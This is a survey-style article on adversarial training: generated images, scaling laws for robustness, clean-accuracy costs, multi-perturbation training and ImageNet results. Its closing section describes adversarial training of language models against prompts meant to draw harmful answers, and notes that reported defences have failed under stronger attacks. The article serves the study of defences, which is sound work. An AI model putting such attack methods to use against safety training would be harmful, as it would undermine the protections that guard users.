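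A generator that only copied its training images would not help improve robustness. To check for copying, Gowal and colleagues found the nearest neighbor of each generated image among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other generated images. For DDPM, the neighbor was a training image 29.29% of the time and a test image 29.17% of the time, so its images are no closer to the training images than to unseen ones. For images made by blending pairs of training images, the neighbor was a training image 90% of the time, which may be why blending did so little to improve robustness.

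Fairly inaccurate pseudo-labels can still work, as they did in the 2019 experiments. With labels from a classifier only 74.47% accurate, the same network still reached 58.15%. A network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43%, four points more than one trained only on the originals.

### From 64% to 74%

Rebuffi and colleagues started with data augmentation, which means altering the existing training images, and then turned to generated images. Earlier attempts to improve adversarial training with augmentation had mostly failed, but they suspected that it would help when combined with weight averaging. Averaging weights from different moments in training works well only if the network was good at all of those moments, and robust overfitting makes the network worse later in training. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, prevents that decline. With weight averaging, CutMix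 alone reached 60.07%, DDPM images alone 63.58%, and the two together 64.20%.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept nearly the same training procedure but changed the generator to EDM, a newer diffusion model. EDM can produce images of a requested class, so the images need no pseudo-labels from a classifier. Its FID was 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the earlier DDPM images. With 50 million EDM images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69%. The 2021 network that reached 66.11% had the same size, batch size and number of passes, and used twice as many generated images, so most of the 4.6-point gain must come from better images. Softened labels, which Wang and colleagues also used, added about half a point in their tests.

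Their other experiments vary the number of images. The network in the next table is a WideResNet-28-10, trained for 400 passes and tested with AutoAttack. A pass always means 50,000 images, counting both original and generated ones.

| Generated images available | Robust accuracy at the best point | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
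| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 generated images, as it had with 500,000 real photographs. Beyond a million, extra images seem to add little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but short training is probably another reason. The run used 35,000 generated images per pass for 400 passes, or 14 million in total, so it could not have used all of a pool of 50 million. Much of the value of generated images is that they make longer training worthwhile. The same network reached 67.31% accuracy when trained for 2,400 passes with 20 million images. Without added images, doubling the passes from 400 to 800 lowered the best accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

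Better generated images improve robust accuracy up to a point. Stopping the diffusion model after five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and a robust accuracy of 57.78%. Robust accuracy rose to 62.81% with ten steps and 63.35% with twenty, but more steps did not help. With the generated images in use, none of the five augmentation methods tested, including CutMix, improved on simple shifts and flips.

Since several groups trained the same two network sizes, it is possible to separate the effect of the images from that of size.

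| Added images | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million weights) | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million weights) | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% | 2.7 |
| Photographs (2020) | 62.80% | 65.88% | 3.1 |
| 1 million, DDPM | 60.73% | 63.58% | 2.9 |
| 100 million, DDPM | 63.44% | 66.11% | 2.7 |
| 1 million, EDM | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.2 |
| 50 million, EDM | 67.17% | 70.69% | 3.5 |

Making the network seven times larger raises robust accuracy by two to four points, regardless of the images used. Adding 50 million good generated images and training for longer, which the extra images allow, raises it by about 13 points at either network size. A small 18-layer network trained with 100 million DDPM images reached 58.50%, more than the WideResNet-70-16 reached without them.

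Using generated images and larger models takes a lot of computation. Each training pass of Wang and colleagues' large network took 9.93 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or almost two weeks for 2,000 passes. At their measured speed, generating 50 million images takes another four and a half days on four GPUs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, concluded that the 70.69% network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it had seen. With the same training computation, they trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has only 79 million weights, on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It saw 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images, mixed with one original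 image for every seven generated ones. By their formula, training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, seven times as many as the network of Wang and colleagues. So of the three points between the two records, about one came from dividing the same computation better between network size and number of images, and two came from using much more computation. The new networks also had slightly better images, from three generators instead of one.

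The 73.71% network was still first on the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack but not under the further attacks described earlier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, which may reflect a lack of submissions as much as a lack of progress. Work on the method continues, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from also training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations, which are partly robust.

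### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training, with an extra term for the quality of the generated images:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the images increase. E is a floor that neither can lower, although better images can. The loss is that of TRADES on test images. A second fit converts it into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

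accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

For the record network, with N = 366 million, D = 500 million and an FID of about 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which sum to a loss of 0.695. The predicted accuracy is 73.6%, close to the 73.71% measured under AutoAttack. Setting terms to zero gives a rough idea of what limits this network's accuracy.

| Change to the record network | Predicted robust accuracy |
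|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Unlimited size | 78.1% |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 79.3% |
| Both | 83.7% |
| Both, with perfect images (FID of 0) | 89.8% |

The last row shows the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. Even with an endless supply of perfect images, getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the record network. The researchers conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and network designs, not just more scale.

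The formula works well within the range of the experiments. It predicted the losses on two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it, and it led to networks that beat the previous record. According to the formula, the best way to divide computation is to increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate, which matches a well-known result for language models.

The forecast goes far beyond that range. The law was fitted to networks with at most 316 million weights, trained on at most 100 million images. For 10³⁰ operations, the formula gives about three trillion weights and 45 trillion images. The best images in the experiments had an FID of 1.65, so the floor for perfect images is also an extrapolation. A second version of the law, which accounts for overfitting to poor images, raises that floor from 0.48 to 0.52 and lowers the limit from 90% to 87%.

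The conversion from loss to accuracy is even weaker. It uses a straight line that would give 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend somewhere, and no experiment shows where. A loss above zero also doesn't have to mean wrong answers. The networks were trained with softened labels, which discourage assigning 100% probability to any answer, so a network that classified every image correctly would still have some loss. The law is good evidence that the 2023 recipe gives small and shrinking returns, but much weaker evidence that the ceiling is at 90%, and it can't predict how a different method would perform.

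### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if attacks changed the true class of some images. Researchers usually assume that a change of 8/255 leaves a horse recognizable as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images and said whether they were confident, and then the three people classified the originals.

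The people did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals, and GPT-4 got 44.12% of the altered ones right. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a cat now looked like a bird. The others showed no clear object.

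Assuming the raters would have recognized all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. This is very close to the limit from the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the two results as supporting each other. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the second version of the law gives 87% and the human figure includes mistakes unrelated to the attack. The raters must have misread more than a tenth of the unaltered images too, which accounts for roughly three of the 9.5 points they missed. The estimate also relies on only three raters, all from one team and all aware of the study's purpose.

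The 90.46% figure doesn't measure human robustness either, because the attack targeted the network, not the people. The 727 invalid images are also specific to this network. Attacks on very robust networks tend to change images in ways that are meaningful to people, so attacking a more robust network might produce a larger share of invalid images.

Whatever the exact count, some images within 8/255 of a horse look like a dog, and the benchmark counts "dog" as an error. CIFAR-10's classes lie more than twice the limit apart, as noted earlier, but that distance is between photographs in the dataset, and the altered images aren't among them. A classifier could therefore still score 100%, but only by giving the original label to images in which people see something else, so a perfect score is the wrong target for a network meant to see as people do. With the 727 images removed, the record network's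 robust accuracy is 79.49%, and the people's average is 96.46%. Most of the network's failures are therefore real errors, made on images that at least some raters could still recognize.

Training may also use images that no longer clearly match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ordinary ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training still teaches the network to call it a horse. They suggest removing such images from training as well as from testing, but did not measure how common such images are or whether removing them helps.

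### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a network's clean accuracy but not that of a similar network trained ordinarily. Bunzel collected the missing figures for the networks in RobustBench. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, 96 have a counterpart of the same or a similar design, and their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of their counterparts. A typical counterpart has 96% clean accuracy, so a drop of that size means about 12 errors per 100 unaltered images instead of 4.

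Only 41 of the 96 matches are exact. Nobody has published an ordinary result for a WideResNet-70-16, for example, so Bunzel compares it with a WideResNet-40-8, whose accuracy of 95.34% is lower than the 96.0% of the much smaller WideResNet-28-10. This probably makes the largest robust networks look better than they should. On CIFAR-10, the average gap for the exact matches alone is 7.92 points, so the approximate matches hardly affect the overall average. They matter more on CIFAR-100, where the average gap is 17.47 points over all 38 networks but 13.96 points over the ten exact matches. The ordinary networks also come from papers and code collections with different training procedures, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

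The average covers everything on the leaderboard since 2018, including failed defenses, and the best recent networks lose much less clean accuracy. Without added images, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 had 84.55% clean accuracy, 11.5 points below the same network with ordinary training. With 20 million generated images and longer training, it had 92.44%, only 3.6 points below. Generated images improved both clean and robust accuracy, and removed about two thirds of the clean-accuracy loss at this size.

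Adaptive smoothing has the smallest gap on the CIFAR-10 list, 0.11 points, and gets its clean accuracy by mixing in an ordinary network. Someone who doesn't need robustness can also choose a more accurate design. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 99.50% accurate, and the ten most robust networks are on average 5.85 points less accurate.

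## Adversarial training on harder images, unseen attacks and language models

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, but only 500 for each of its 100 classes instead of 5,000, and robust accuracy on it is much lower. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 is 42.66%, for the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images.

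| CIFAR-100 network | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | None | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (2024) | None | 65.93% | 32.52% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 1 million generated | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million generated | 75.22% | 42.66% |

On CIFAR-100, generated images and the longer training they allow raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 by 12.6 points, nearly as much as on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is still lower on CIFAR-100, but only partly because its images are harder to classify. An attack within 8/255 also fools the best CIFAR-100 network on 43% of the images the network otherwise classifies correctly, compared with 21% for the best CIFAR-10 network.

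Some claimed gains shrank here too. MeanSparse appeared to raise the top network's accuracy to 44.78%, but a further attack reduced it to 42.25%, below the original network's accuracy. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet has 28.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, five percentage points less than they had measured.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others, have scored higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 44.07% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 74.97% on CIFAR-10, above the leaderboard's best on both. Most of the lead over the 2023 network came from longer training and a larger model. After 2,000 passes with the same generated images, the paper's smaller transformer, which has only a third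 as many weights as the WideResNet-70-16, reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10, against 70.69% for the WideResNet. The network that reached 74.97% took 10,000 passes, which would take almost two days on a TPU v4-256 system at the reported speed.

Transformers also depend heavily on added training images. The smaller transformer's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with only the original CIFAR-10 images to 73.77% with nine generated images added for every original one.

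### ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels. The usual limit on perturbations is ℓ∞ = 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10, so robust accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made one change to the network and three to its training. Many modern networks begin by cutting the image into separate patches and turning each into a list of numbers in a single step. They replaced this first stage with a ConvStem, a few ordinary convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually and process overlapping areas. They then started adversarial training from a network already trained to classify unaltered ImageNet images, altered the training images heavily (for example by blending pairs or erasing parts), and trained for 300 passes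 through the training data instead of 50.

The table shows the effect on ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 28.6 million weights. Each row includes the changes from the rows above. All training used ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 columns measure robustness to a type of attack not used in training.

| Training | ℓ∞ = 4/255, patches | ℓ∞ = 4/255, ConvStem | ℓ2 = 2, patches | ℓ2 = 2, ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
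| Random initial weights, 50 passes | 37.1% | 37.6% | 28.9% | 40.2% |
| Start from an ordinary network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Heavy alterations | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.1% | 47.8% |
| 300 passes | 48.6% | 49.5% | 38.0% | 48.4% |

The training changes account for almost all of the gain under ℓ∞, where the ConvStem adds at most one point. Under ℓ2, the ConvStem adds ten points to the final network, and Singh and colleagues could not explain why. The order of the training changes also matters, since heavily altering the training images helped only because the network already classified well. A ConvNeXt trained this way from random weights failed to learn.

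Their best larger network, with 88.8 million weights, reached 56.28%. A version trained against a slightly weaker attack rose from 56.1% to 57.3% when they enlarged the test images to 256 by 256 pixels. This gain is surprising because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. The same design reached only 33.2% at 8/255, the limit used for CIFAR-10, even after further training at that limit.

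Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 59.6% to 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy. They trained a vision transformer with about a billion weights on data that included DataComp-1B, a collection of some 1.3 billion web images.

Because web images come with captions instead of class labels, Wang, Li and colleagues used an already trained text network to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They then trained the image network to produce, for each altered image, a list similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels cut computation by three quarters and lowered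 robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%.

They also varied the size of the network and the training set. The table below shows accuracy under 20-step PGD and computation relative to the first row.

| Network | Largest training set | Images seen in the first stage | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 1 | 54.7% |
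| ViT-H, larger | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 3.4 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 1 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 2 | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | LAION, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 5.2 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H, larger | DataComp, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 22.7 | 68.2% |

Using a larger network alone barely improved accuracy. Using more varied images raised it by 1.4 points without any additional training, and training longer on them raised it further. The record network took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

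Few research groups have the resources for this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses two older designs, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, among its main robust ImageNet networks. Robustness also still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench are on average 8.52 points less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same or the closest standard design.

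### Why robustness to one kind of change does not carry over

Adversarial training minimizes the loss over one set of permitted changes, so it does not reward robustness to changes outside that set. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, for some tasks, a model that is robust to changes within an ℓ∞ limit cannot also be robust to changes within an ℓ1 limit. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an ℓ1 attacker can change a few values a lot.

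Their proof uses the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the weak features, which add up to about 300. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist the ℓ∞ attacker and on the weak features to resist the ℓ1 attacker.

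The classifier can't resist both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. Either the label is +1 and an ℓ∞ attacker reversed the weak features, or the label is −1 and an ℓ1 attacker reversed the strong feature. The two cases look identical, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

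The conflict also appears in photographs, though it is less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an ℓ1 limit of about 7.8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or both. They counted an image as robust to both kinds of attack only if neither succeeded.

| Training attack | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
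| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | not listed here | 59.4% |
| Both, larger loss | not listed here | 61.1% |

The last two rows show the two obvious ways to extend the min-max problem to more than one kind of adversarial example. One trains on an example of each kind and averages the losses, and the other trains only on whichever example has the larger loss. Both build every kind of example for every image, so the computation grows with the number of kinds. A single network that did as well against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks as the networks trained on each alone could have reached up to 66.2%. Training on both kinds scored at least five points below that limit.

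Small rotations and shifts of the image are even more effective against a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could use either these or ℓ∞ changes. Training on both kinds raised accuracy to 65.7%. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes then lowered it to 56.0%, because the network had never trained on combinations of the two.

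On MNIST, training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together led to gradient masking. Like Mądry and colleagues' network, the network learned thresholds that filter out any pixel value below the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so gradient attacks can miss this change. These attacks made the network look more robust than it was, and attacks that don't use gradients lowered its accuracy to about 50%. Even training with strong PGD attacks can produce masking when the network has to resist several kinds of change.

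### The price of training on several kinds

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to reduce the conflict. Their method builds an adversarial example for each of the two most conflicting limits, usually ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and minimizes

loss = larger of the two losses + λ × KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x″) )

Here x′ is the example for the limit the network already resists, x″ is the example for the other limit, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The KL term includes only images that the network still classifies correctly at x′. It pulls the output at x″ toward the output at x′, so that the network keeps its existing robustness while it learns the new kind. When training from scratch, Jiang and Singh also add the part of an ordinary training update that points in the same direction as the adversarial one.

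The tests used 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks with limits of ℓ∞ = 8/255, ℓ2 = 0.5 and ℓ1 = 12. RAMP kept 44.6% accuracy when the attacker could use any of the three attack types, compared with 44.0% for training on whichever type caused the largest loss. Results varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so this lead could be chance. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes had 47.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone and three points more accuracy on clean images.

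The loss is larger for the strongest networks. The next table shows three published ℓ∞ networks that Jiang and Singh trained further with RAMP. The first column of figures comes from RobustBench.

| Original network | ℓ∞ accuracy before | ℓ∞ accuracy after | Accuracy under all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 65.88% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | 62.80% | 55.9% | 52.9% |
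| Robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 55.9% | 52.7% |

The networks started more than six points apart under ℓ∞ and ended within about a point of each other, so most of the ℓ∞ advantage from the larger network and better training disappeared. Still, 53% under all three limits is far better than the 7.8% that the ℓ∞ leader in Scionis and colleagues' comparison had under the ℓ1 limit alone. On ImageNet, the best network trained with RAMP had 29.1% under all three limits.

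*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights and reports the best accuracy so far at two other combinations of limits.

### Attacks outside the training set

A defender can't train on attacks nobody has thought of yet. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of attack, including color shifts, small local distortions and simulated compression errors, at 20 strengths each. None of the networks had trained on all nine.

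Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained specifically on that attack, then multiplied by 100. A network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the small network has 60%. The highest average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76, but no network scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. Since the small network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, every network had at most 3.3% accuracy on at least one attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

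The worst-case score is harsh because one failure in 180 determines it. But at each of those strengths, a specialist did much better, so the images were still recognizable. Local distortions that move pixels around were the hardest attacks. On one of these, elastic, even the best network averaged only 38.48.

A network could also get a good average score without training on more kinds of change. The second-best network scored 65.44 after training only on ℓ2 changes, with a million generated images. In separate tests, generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Larger networks usually do better under the limit used in training, but they often did worse on other attacks.

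Jiang and Singh found that training on several limits helped moderately against unfamiliar kinds of change. They tested six, including artificial fog and snow. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes got 19.1% of images right under all six, and a RAMP network got 26.1%. Very large training sets also seem to help against pixel limits not used in training. The billion-weight ImageNet network of Wang, Li and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ changes but kept 70.4% accuracy at ℓ2 = 2 and 46.7% at ℓ1 = 75, about 13 or 14 points above the previous best. They did not report tests on distortions, which caused the most trouble in MultiRobustBench.

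Another approach is to update the network whenever a new attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) does this while penalizing changes in the logits, so that the network stays robust to older attacks. *Auto-ART* points out that this gives no guarantee against the next unfamiliar attack. On leading CIFAR-10 networks, it measured a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness over several kinds of change.

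### Language models

The min-max problem also applies to language models, where the attacker wants a harmful answer instead of a wrong class. The outer problem is to train the model to give a safe answer even to the worst prompt. The inner problem, finding that prompt, is harder than for images because text is discrete. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by 3% as they can a pixel. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ choices, and searching them for every training example is slow.

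The model itself works with continuous numbers, however. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in 2024, alters these lists directly:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, e(x) + δ, y) ]

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, y is a safe answer, and S limits the size of the change δ. The inner step can now follow the gradient, as PGD does for images. Their loss also penalizes the harmful answer and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

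The altered embeddings usually match no real text, so the training attacker can make changes that no user can. But a real attacker can rewrite the whole request, which may move the embeddings much further than S allows. Robustness to one attacker therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to the other, just as ℓ∞ training doesn't guarantee robustness to rotations. Xhonneux and colleagues did report that their models also became better at resisting attacks written in real text.

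Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden activations that the model computes from the embeddings. The idea is that these activations represent meaning more directly, so one small change to them can stand in for many differently worded prompts. The attack used during training also doesn't require an example of the wording that would cause the failure.

Both methods can make a model less useful. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, much as the small MNIST networks became robust by giving the same answer for every image. Tests therefore have to count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers. Protection reported for language models has not always held under stronger tests. *Auto-ART* cites a defended model on which the attack success rate rose from 2% to 50%, though that model may not have been adversarially trained.
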